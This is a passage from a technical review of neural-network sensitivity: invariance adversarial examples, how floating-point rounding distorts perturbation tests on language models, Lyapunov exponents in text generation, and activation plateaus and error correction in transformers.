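The conflict may result from a poor choice of training radius in these experiments. In the small example, any radius below 0.5 removes it. Both groups of researchers recommend choosing radii more carefully. The usual radius for colour photographs, 8/255, is far smaller than the 0.3 or 0.4 common for digits. In 2020, networks for photographs were not robust enough for the conflict to be visible.

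A smaller radius helps less than the example suggests, because real classes are not all the same distance apart. In the 2019 experiments, some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into each other than others. A radius small enough for the closest pair leaves the network unprotected against harmless changes to other digits. The choice of norm causes a similar problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added barely visible random noise of the same overall size to another copy of the original. No single radius can require a network to give the noisy copy the original label and still let it label the pineapple correctly. A distance measure that always placed pictures of the same class closer together would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as the classification task itself.

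Data augmentation makes incidental features less reliable by adding altered copies of the training pictures, such as slightly rotated or shifted digits, that keep their true labels. In the small example, randomising b would leave a as the only useful feature. When Tramèr and colleagues used augmentation with digits, the networks agreed with people more often on altered images. Those trained with large radii were still worse than an undefended network, so augmentation only reduced the conflict.

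Other evidence suggests that robustness training can reduce another kind of invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make pictures of two different things produce nearly the same raw scores in a robust network. The 2018 study had shown that this was easy in ordinary networks. A network can therefore keep the same top answer when it should change, even though its raw scores do change.

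### Invariance testing in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have moved from digits to photographs and from small changes to large ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) introduced a search that needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort its results. The search alters a picture as much as possible while keeping the response of one chosen unit in the network the same. In a robust network, it found larger changes, measured in pixels, than standard tests with shifts and rotations did. The researchers recruited 25 people to judge whether the altered pictures were still recognisable.

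In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large a set of pictures a network accepts as one class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated how many independent directions the collection covered. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its main directions, the measure is

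d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

which equals the number of directions when all the variances are the same. The small colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consist of 3,072 numbers. An undefended network's "cats" covered about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class covered about 10. Most of what the network accepted looked like noise to a person.

This may link the two kinds of error. If the set of images a network accepts as cats extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it, and a small change is enough to make the network answer "cat". In a simplified geometric model, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Among 18 real networks, those with smaller sets were more robust to ordinary attacks, but even the most robust remained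 very far from human perception.

This finding is compatible with the results for digits, where more robust networks were more invariant, because the two studies looked at different regions of input space. Tramèr and colleagues examined pictures close to real digits, and some of their networks had learned to resist changes large enough to alter the class. Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures far from any photograph and judged robustness at a perturbation radius of 8/255, which seldom alters the class. Robustness training may well shrink the set of nonsense images that a network accepts and, if the radius is too large, also make the network insensitive to real changes near the training data.

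In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji reversed the usual attack by looking for changes larger than a set size that left the classifier's answer the same. The altered CIFAR-10 images became coloured noise, yet the classifier still gave all of them their original labels, with a confidence of about 1.0. A second network of a different design, which Borji used as a stand-in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of them.

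Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%. Borji concludes that the loss of picture content alone does not explain the gap. But a second network is a doubtful substitute for people, since it may fail on patterns that would not mislead a person. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network, but it was too small to separate the effect of the deliberate changes from that of random noise. Borji released the materials for a larger human study but could not collect the data.

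People can't give many of these pictures any label, so those pictures are also not invariance-based adversarial examples as defined above. The right response to such a picture is low confidence or a refusal to answer, rather than a different class. Detectors that look for low confidence caught none of them. A detector that compared the network's internal activations with those for normal pictures caught all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it. A network trained to resist ordinary attacks, with 45% robust accuracy, was just as easy to fool in this way as an undefended one.

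## Very small changes to language-model inputs and rounding error

Rounding can erase a very small change to a language model's input or add errors larger than the change. Either way, the test measures the computer's arithmetic more than the model's sensitivity.

### How far apart neighbouring numbers are

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. For example, 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶. The 32-bit format divides that interval into 2²³ equal steps, so each gap is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. BFloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, divides the same interval into only 2⁷ steps.

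| Format | Steps per interval | Gap near 0.01 | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFloat16 | 2⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0078 |
| FP16, another 16-bit format | 2¹⁰ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00098 |
| 32-bit | 2²³ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 64-bit | 2⁵² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. In the 32-bit format, the storable numbers near 0.01 are about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. If a tester adds 10⁻¹⁰ to one of them, the result rounds back to the original number. Adding 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ takes it just past the halfway point, so it rounds up by 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost twice the intended change. In BFloat16, changes to a number near 0.01 that are smaller than about 0.00003, or 0.3% of the number, are lost.

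The gaps between the values a floating-point format can represent are narrower around small numbers. Suppose a tester spreads a change with a Euclidean norm of 10⁻¹⁰ evenly over an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so that each should change by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². In the 32-bit format, a change that small is rounded away unless the number's magnitude is below about 0.00003, so whether any of the change reaches the model depends on the few smallest numbers in the embedding.

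Rounding continues inside the network. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses the standard model of this error, in which each addition or multiplication gives the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is no larger than the precision of the format. The order of additions can therefore affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BFloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap. On graphics processors, the order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests are processed together.

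### Three ranges of perturbation size

In April 2026, Islam and colleagues examined how rounding error affects perturbation tests. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, mainly at 32-bit precision. The prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They perturbed the embeddings and measured the change in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model calculates a score for every possible next token. Their results therefore did not depend on how the model picks a token from those scores.

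The researchers call the response per unit of perturbation, D(ε, v), the effective directional condition number. To compare it with the model's true slopes, they calculated the singular vectors of the Jacobian, which are perpendicular directions, each with its own slope, called its singular value. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the 4,096 singular values ranged from 615.3 to almost zero.

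At a perturbation size of 0.1, the response was larger in directions with larger singular values, as expected. This is the signal-dominated regime. At 10⁻¹⁰, rounding errors dominated the result, so steep directions, almost flat ones and a random one all showed similar, very large amplification. The researchers call this the chaotic regime. In the constant regime, below a threshold that depended on the input, not a single bit of the final state changed.

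For the example prompt, the largest perturbation that left the final state unchanged averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over all 4,096 directions and bore little relation to the slopes. Within one plane, it ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of about four, although the researchers describe this range as four orders of magnitude. The same regimes appeared in BFloat16 at larger perturbation sizes and in the 64-bit format at smaller ones.

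A simple calculation shows why all directions look alike at small sizes. Suppose rounding adds a random difference of about 0.0001 to the final state, whatever the perturbation. If this difference is independent of the true response, and σ is the true slope, then

D ≈ √(σ² + (0.0001/ε)²)

| Perturbation size ε | D if the slope is 615 | D if the slope is 31 | D if the slope is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
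| 10⁻³ | 615 | 31 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 623 | 105 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10,019 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a perturbation of 10⁻⁸, rounding error would lead a tester to record a response of about 10,000 even in a direction that doesn't affect the model's output. The apparent sensitivity also rises as the perturbation shrinks, so a tester could mistake it for the butterfly effect, as with the hardware noise in AI weather models.

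### Why the median is zero and the mean is in the millions

Islam and colleagues also increased the perturbation in many tiny steps. At each step, they divided the change in the final state by the change in the perturbation to get a local slope.

| Model and prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Largest drift of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.00010 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 |
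| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.00029 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.00034 |

Most very small steps in the input are rounded away without altering any stored number, so the measured slope is exactly zero for those steps, and the median slope is zero too. Occasionally a number crosses a rounding boundary and the final state jumps. Dividing even a small jump by a tiny step gives a very large slope.

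Suppose a tester takes 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹² and the final state jumps by 0.0001 at 20 of them, sometimes back towards where it started. Each jump has a slope of 100 million, so the mean slope over all the steps is 2 million. If the jumps largely cancel, the final state may stay within about 0.0001 of its starting point. When all the steps are the same size, the mean slope is the total size of the jumps divided by the width of the range tested. It is a poor guide to how the model responds to a larger change.

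### Averaging out the rounding error

The researchers could recover the true slope by repeating the measurement with noise. They added small random perturbations of about 10⁻⁹ to the baseline input and to the perturbed input, averaged the final states for each, and then took the difference:

D_avg = ‖average of f(x + εv + noise) − average of f(x + noise)‖ / ε

The noise makes the rounding errors differ from run to run, so averaging partly cancels them while keeping the response to εv. In the steepest direction, the estimate was above 900 with a single run and about 600 with 10 runs. By 100 runs it had settled close to the true value of 615.3, and increasing to 4,000 runs changed it little.

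Averaging takes more runs in flatter directions, because the slope is smaller relative to the rounding error and independent errors shrink only with the square root of the number of runs. If rounding adds about 650 to the estimate, as the figure of 900 suggests, reducing that to a tenth of a slope of 31 would take more than 40,000 runs. A larger perturbation reduces the error with less computation, as long as the model still responds almost linearly. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, compared estimated slopes with exact derivatives in 64-bit arithmetic. The error fell as the step shrank to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, then grew as rounding error became dominant, so the best step was far larger than the smallest one the computer could represent.

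Random noise is also an unreliable stand-in for rounding. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) tested how noise affected the gradients of the language model Gemma-4-12B on prompts that included images. Noise of one part in ten million, scaled to each number separately, changed almost nothing. Scaling the noise to each token's overall size instead almost exactly reversed the direction of the gradient for one prompt, because small numbers received far more noise than rounding would have given them.

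### How much the jumps matter

There is strong evidence that rounding dominates the smallest-scale test, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that language models operate at the edge of numerical chaos. In three of the four sets of prompts, the final state never drifted by more than about 0.0003. The top-scoring token led the runner-up by an average of between 0.5 and 1, and in those three sets the average lead stayed the same to four decimal places throughout the perturbations.

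For the study's most striking images, the researchers altered the embedding of "The capital of France is", for which one token normally has a clear lead, until two tokens had almost equal scores. They mapped which token scored highest as they changed the embedding by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions. A smooth function would normally divide such a small map into two regions with one boundary. The maps had between 779 and 866 regions, and about 16% of neighbouring points had different top-scoring tokens. These maps show what can happen when two tokens are nearly tied, but not how often ordinary prompts produce such ties.

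The comparison between models is also limited. The researchers tested GPT-OSS on only 10 prompts per dataset, compared with 100 for Llama, and ran it on a CPU because it did not fit on their GPUs at 32-bit precision. They suggest that GPT-OSS is more stable because of its normalisation, but the hardware and the choice of prompts could also explain the difference.

Their claim that numerical differences explain failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together, is speculative. They cite failure rates of 23% and 31% from other studies but did not run any multi-agent system themselves. Errors in planning or communication could cause the same failures.

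*TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding bugs in large training runs, is more reassuring. It reports that relative rounding errors in a GPT model stayed within a small multiple of the format's precision, with similar patterns in Llama. The two findings are compatible. If the 4,096 numbers in the final state are each about 1 in size, their overall magnitude is 64, so a drift of 0.0001 is a relative change of less than two parts in a million. That is only about 13 times the precision of the 32-bit format.

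The size of a drift also does not determine its effect on the next token. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) found that, in a small GPT-2, random rounding in an inner layer mostly raised or lowered all the token scores by the same amount, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Rounding in the output layer changed the differences between scores, which affects the probabilities. A tester should therefore report the top token's lead over the second as well as the change in the final state. Random perturbations may also miss the worst cases. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) describes a way to search for input changes that maximise a model's rounding error.

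### How one changed token alters the rest of a text

Each token a language model chooses becomes part of the input for every later one, so a rounding error too small to matter in a single pass can have a large effect if it changes which token the model chooses.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of rounding error by giving four language models the same questions under 12 hardware configurations. These combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same text every time. The table shows the standard deviation across configurations for two of the models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

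| Model and measure | BFloat16 | FP16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer length | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer length | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering, which gives small errors more chances to change a token. The researchers allowed it 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for the Qwen model. With 30 problems, a difference of 9 percentage points is fewer than three answers. The change in the text was clearer on a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, where the DeepSeek model's text differed between configurations on more than 90% of the problems in BFloat16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

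The texts diverged where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. In one example, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead and continued from there.

Yuan and colleagues offer a partial remedy called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BFloat16 but converts them to 32-bit numbers for each calculation. It reduced the share of differing texts to below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running entirely in 32-bit. Their results mean that a different output in a perturbation test is weak evidence of sensitivity unless the tester has also repeated the unperturbed prompt under the same range of conditions.

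### What an exponent means when the output is a series of tokens

Researchers use the term "Lyapunov exponent" in two different ways, so they appear to disagree about whether anyone has measured one for text generation. In a November 2026 survey, Farid writes that this exponent "has not been measured for language models", but a table in the same survey lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured and cites two papers from earlier that year.

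Farid defines the exponent through the Jacobian of each generation step. Multiplying the Jacobians of K successive steps gives the effect of the whole sequence on an infinitely small perturbation, and the exponent is

Λ = (1/K) ln(largest singular value of the product)

In *Chaos in reason* (2026), one of the two papers, Jaca, Török and Benedek instead tracked the distance between pairs of actual runs. In July 2026, they added random perturbations with a total size of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to a prompt's embeddings, then let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate text by greedy decoding. They compared the hidden states of the two runs over a sliding window of 16 tokens.

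In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first chose identical tokens, the distance between their hidden states often shrank, and the fitted exponent was negative. When the runs eventually chose different tokens, the distance jumped, the exponent became positive, and the texts soon had little in common. Because the distance grew in jumps, exponential curves generally fitted it poorly. The researchers say that the discrete tokens prevent a reliable overall estimate of the largest exponent, and they recommend recording how many tokens the runs generate before they first differ.

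The usual definition of the exponent takes the starting gap to zero before the number of steps goes to infinity, so it would not capture the jump. Unless two tokens are exactly tied, a small enough gap changes no tokens over any fixed number of steps. The exponent then describes only the period when the texts are identical, and it could be negative even for a model whose text changes completely after a slightly larger perturbation.

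The average wait before the first different token may be inversely proportional to the size of the perturbation. Suppose that the top token leads by less than 0.01 at one position in 1,000, and that a perturbation shifts the lead by 0.01 in a random direction. Half of these shifts widen the lead, so the perturbation changes a token about once every 2,000 positions. If small leads are evenly distributed, a perturbation one tenth as large changes a token about once every 20,000 positions. Both estimates assume that the hidden difference neither grows nor shrinks while the tokens agree. In ordinary chaos, making the perturbation ten times smaller would add a fixed amount to the wait instead of multiplying it by ten.

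Jaca and colleagues also limited the model's attention to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the perturbation could not spread and the texts never separated. They separated almost immediately with very short windows and after a delay with long ones. At intermediate lengths, identical new tokens filled the window before any token choice had changed. The model could then no longer attend to the perturbed prompt, so the texts stayed the same. A flat response in a long generation can therefore mean that the model no longer has access to the perturbation.

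Rounding may have influenced these runs too. When the researchers shrank a perturbation and followed it through the layers, the response eventually stopped shrinking. They attribute this to the FP16 format, in which adjacent numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00049 apart. The perturbations in their generation tests totalled at most about that much. Repeating the tests at 32-bit precision would show whether the texts separate at the same point.

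Horváth (November 2026) uses the term in a third way in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*. Horváth swapped two tokens in each of 1,000 prompts and generated 1,000 tokens at a time. The "Lyapunov-like" values were negative for all six models in the main table, but this doesn't by itself show that differences die out, because the method subtracts a constant from each distance before calculating its growth. For one group of runs, typical distances settled at 0.70 and the constant was 0.47. If the distance stays at 0.70, the calculation gives ln(0.23/0.70), or about −1.1, even though the distance hasn't shrunk. Horváth cautions that the value is not a rigorous exponent and that it depends partly on the estimation method.

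### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

The other paper in Farid's table avoids the jumps by changing the system. In Jones's experiments from October 2026, the model's next input at each step is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the embedding of one chosen token. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". The prompt stays fixed, and each new mixture replaces the previous one. This loop is smooth in most of the models, so a Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning. Jones states that this system differs from ordinary generation, in which the context grows.

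Jones measured exponents much as Hassanzadeh and colleagues did for Lorenz 96, resetting the gap between two runs to 10⁻⁶ after each step. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the loop could be periodic or chaotic, depending mainly on the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, and on the strength of a fixed vector added to the model's internal state. In the most detailed map, for a model with 0.5 billion weights, about 30% of the settings gave a positive exponent and no repeating cycle.

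To check that a positive exponent was not just rounding, Jones used a simple rule. If the true exponent is λ, the relative size of the rounding noise is s and the starting gap is ε, the measured value should be about

max{λ, ln(√2 s/ε)}

When the true exponent is 0.3 and the noise is 10⁻⁷, a gap of 10⁻⁶ gives the correct value, but a gap of 10⁻⁸ gives 2.6 and a gap of 10⁻⁹ gives 5.0. An exponent that rises as the gap shrinks is produced by noise, because a true exponent doesn't depend on the gap. This effect explained some false positive exponents in Jones's early runs of a model with 70 billion weights, where one calculation had used 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers.

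The loop's behaviour also determined whether rounding errors mattered. Jones ran the small model twice from the same starting point in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the processor grouped the requests. The two runs separated by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at about the time predicted from their exponents, but stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 periodic loops. When Jones kept the grouping fixed, all repeated runs were identical to the last bit. In BFloat16, the runs separated within two steps in almost all loops, including the periodic ones, because the rounding errors were much larger.

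| Source | What the model receives as its next input | What the reported exponent describes | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | The token it chose | Distance between two runs, before and after their first different token | Negative, then positive |
| Horváth | The token it chose or sampled | Change in distance after subtracting a constant | Negative |
| Jones | A mixture of all tokens | Growth of a tiny gap in a smooth loop | Positive or negative |
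| Farid's definition | The token it chose or sampled | Greatest stretching by the Jacobians of successive steps | Not measured |

### When rounding changes an answer

Jones tested how often Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school mathematics problems changed when the batch size went from 16 prompts to 8. Two different texts can reach the same answer, so this test doesn't count every change in the text. With a published method that feeds mixtures of tokens back into the model, 21% of the answers changed. When both runs received the same recorded mixtures, only 6% changed, so most of the difference came from feedback rather than from rounding in a single pass. With ordinary greedy reasoning, 2.3% changed. The mixture method solved at most 30% of the problems, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses.

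Jones then tested three models trained to reason at length, this time with ordinary sampled tokens. The change in grouping altered 10% to 22% of their answers. None of the 477 answers that a model finished within its token limit in both runs changed, so all 132 altered answers were to problems on which the model reached the limit at least once.

This does not prove that rounding is harmless to completed reasoning, because the problems a model finishes quickly are probably easier. When Jones raised the limit from 1,536 to 4,096 reasoning tokens for one model, the change in grouping still altered 17% of its sampled answers.

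## Perturbing the internal activations of language models

Researchers can also perturb a language model's activations partway through its calculation. The later layers often barely respond, even to changes far larger than any rounding error. This may mean that the model is correcting errors in its activations, or that it has stopped using information that should affect its answer.

### How the test works

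The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer updates for each token, layer by layer:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

Here xᵢ is the list that enters layer i, and cᵢ is that layer's contribution. Part of the contribution comes from attention and part from a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Researchers call the list's contents at a given layer an activation.

To run the test, a researcher feeds the model some ordinary text and saves the activation at an early layer, usually for the last token. The researcher then replaces that activation with a perturbed copy, runs the remaining layers and measures how far the activation at a late layer has moved.

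Adding a vector to an activation usually changes its length as well as its direction. To study direction alone, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation while keeping its length constant, which they call a norm-matched perturbation. If a is the activation and u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, a rotation by an angle α gives

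a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

In two dimensions, rotating (10, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the response exceeds a chosen threshold. A larger angle means the model is less sensitive in that direction.

### Plateaus and stable regions

The idea for these tests came from a theory about how models store information. Language models probably represent more features (properties such as "this text is in French") than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also produces a faint false signal along others. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that compute with such features, and added error-correction layers to keep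 the computation reliable in deep networks. A correction step might turn a reading of 0.1 into 0 and a reading of 0.9 into 1. A network that works this way should not be affected by small changes to its activations.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (July 2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated GPT-2's activations between the first and second layers in random directions. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its own length. They called this flat range an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed as soon as the rotation began.

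The comparison with artificial activations is better evidence of a plateau than the flat curve is. The researchers measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which grows as the square of a small change in the probabilities, so its curve starts flat even in a network with no plateau. Later studies mostly used the ordinary distance between activations, which does not have this problem.

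Heimersheim and Mendel also found shorter plateaus when they rotated an activation towards another real one than when they rotated it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this finding. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) had introduced a better baseline for such comparisons, and effects they found might explain much of the difference between the two directions.

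In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very", the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. They called the flat areas stable regions. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate, which they took to mean that both prompts lay in the same region.

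The researchers then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, so the architecture alone does not produce stable regions. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

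In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) report that plateaus build up gradually from layer to layer. When they repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large, holding the output of the attention blocks at its average value made little difference, but doing the same to the feedforward blocks removed the plateaus entirely.

### Pure directions and mixtures

If plateaus come from error correction, the model's sensitivity should depend on the direction of the perturbation, because the model has to ignore faint interference spread over many features while still responding when a single feature changes. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction, which they call feature-specific error correction. They perturbed Gemma-2-9B at layer 2, measured the response at the second-to-last layer, and took the median over 30 activations from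 short pieces of web text.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so they used three kinds of candidates:

- **Contrastive directions** are average differences between the activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
- **SAE directions** come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a long list.
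- **MELBO directions** come from a search for the directions that change later activations the most.

The researchers also used three controls: random directions, the directions along which ordinary activations vary most (PCA), and average differences between activations for unrelated texts. The last control is the strictest, because they built it the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept.

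For each pair of directions, the researchers found the breaking angles α₁ and α₂ of the pure directions. They then rotated towards mixtures of the two, where a mixing angle φ of 0° means only the first direction and 90° only the second. They fitted the breaking angle α of each mixture with the equation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This curve is a superellipse. When p is 2, it is an ordinary ellipse, and as p increases, it bulges towards a rectangle. Each direction is scaled by its own breaking angle, so p measures how much less sensitive the model is to mixtures of the pure directions, not how sensitive it is to the pure directions themselves.

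If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture (φ = 45°) breaks the plateau when

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.4, the ratio is 1.06, so the sine of the angle at which the plateau ends is about 6% larger for the mixture than for either pure direction. If the plateau ends at 40° for the pure directions, it ends at about 43° for the mixture.

Three degrees is a small difference, but real interference would be spread over many features instead of two. If the same law held for n equally sensitive directions at right angles, the ratio for an even mixture would be n^(1/2 − 1/p):

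| Exponent p | Extra sine needed, mixture of 2 | Extra sine needed, mixture of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% | 35% |
| 2.4 | 6% | 47% |
| 3 | 12% | 115% |

The researchers tested only pairs, so the last column is an extrapolation. It suggests that a modest exponent could still give useful protection against widely spread noise.

An exponent of 2 could not protect every feature in this way. The response would then follow a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and superposition means there are more features than dimensions.

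The measured exponents for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the strongest. It held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of response. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones.

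The MELBO result is weaker evidence because its confidence interval overlaps that of the random differences. MELBO also selects directions that produce unusually strong responses, so it is less surprising that mixtures of them produce weaker ones.

The researchers also tried the method on a small network that uses only 1,024 neurons to remove noise from 4,096 to 16,384 known features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The language-model exponents may therefore be too low, since the candidate directions are only roughly right. But the small network was built to suppress noise, so the test shows that the method can detect error correction, not that language models perform it.

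A high exponent also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Natural and artificial activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues rotated activations through a full circle and measured how much a later layer's output changed per degree. They call a range of angles over which the output changes slowly a basin. They compared natural activations with artificial ones, which were either random draws with the same mean and covariance or "shuffled" activations that combined numbers from different natural ones.

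Both natural and artificial activations lay in basins. Rotating from one natural activation to another usually crossed a barrier where the output changed quickly, whereas artificial activations generally shared one basin. The height of this barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.996 in three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A flat response around an activation is therefore not a reliable sign that the activation is natural. In the GPT-2 study, by contrast, artificial activations had no plateau. The two studies used different models, layers and measures, and nobody has established which difference explains the disagreement.

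Finlayson and colleagues also found that natural activations usually grow longer from one layer to the next, while artificial ones shrink at many layers. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. They interpret this as error correction, but the evidence is indirect because an activation can reach a natural length without carrying the right information.

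Better evidence that basins matter comes from steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. When Finlayson and colleagues moved one token's activation into a "refusal" basin, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to answer a harmless question. In another test, they steered a Llama model from English to Chinese. Choosing the steering strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin, worked better than the best fixed strength. On general web text, the share of non-Chinese tokens fell from 8.2% to 6.6%, and the share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. These gains are modest, but they confirm a prediction the researchers derived from the basins.

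In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations by adding up SAE directions, and found weaker plateaus around them than around real activations. The plateaus were still weaker when the artificial activations matched real ones in how often the directions are active and in the angles between them. If an activation were just a sum of a few features, the artificial activations should have had normal plateaus. Either SAE directions miss some of what GPT-2 represents, or plateaus depend on more than which features are present.

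### Error correction or lost information

The differences between directions favour error correction as the explanation. The model is less responsive to mixtures of two concepts than to either concept alone. Transformers' bias towards low-sensitivity functions might cause a general loss of sensitivity, but that would not by itself produce this difference.

Ordinary runs of language models also show selective correction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Along the directions in which the earlier contribution was largest, the next layer tended either to cancel a change almost completely or to increase it by about half. The pattern was absent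 early in training and developed later. It can't fully explain plateaus, because other researchers found plateaus or stable regions in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which lack the pattern.

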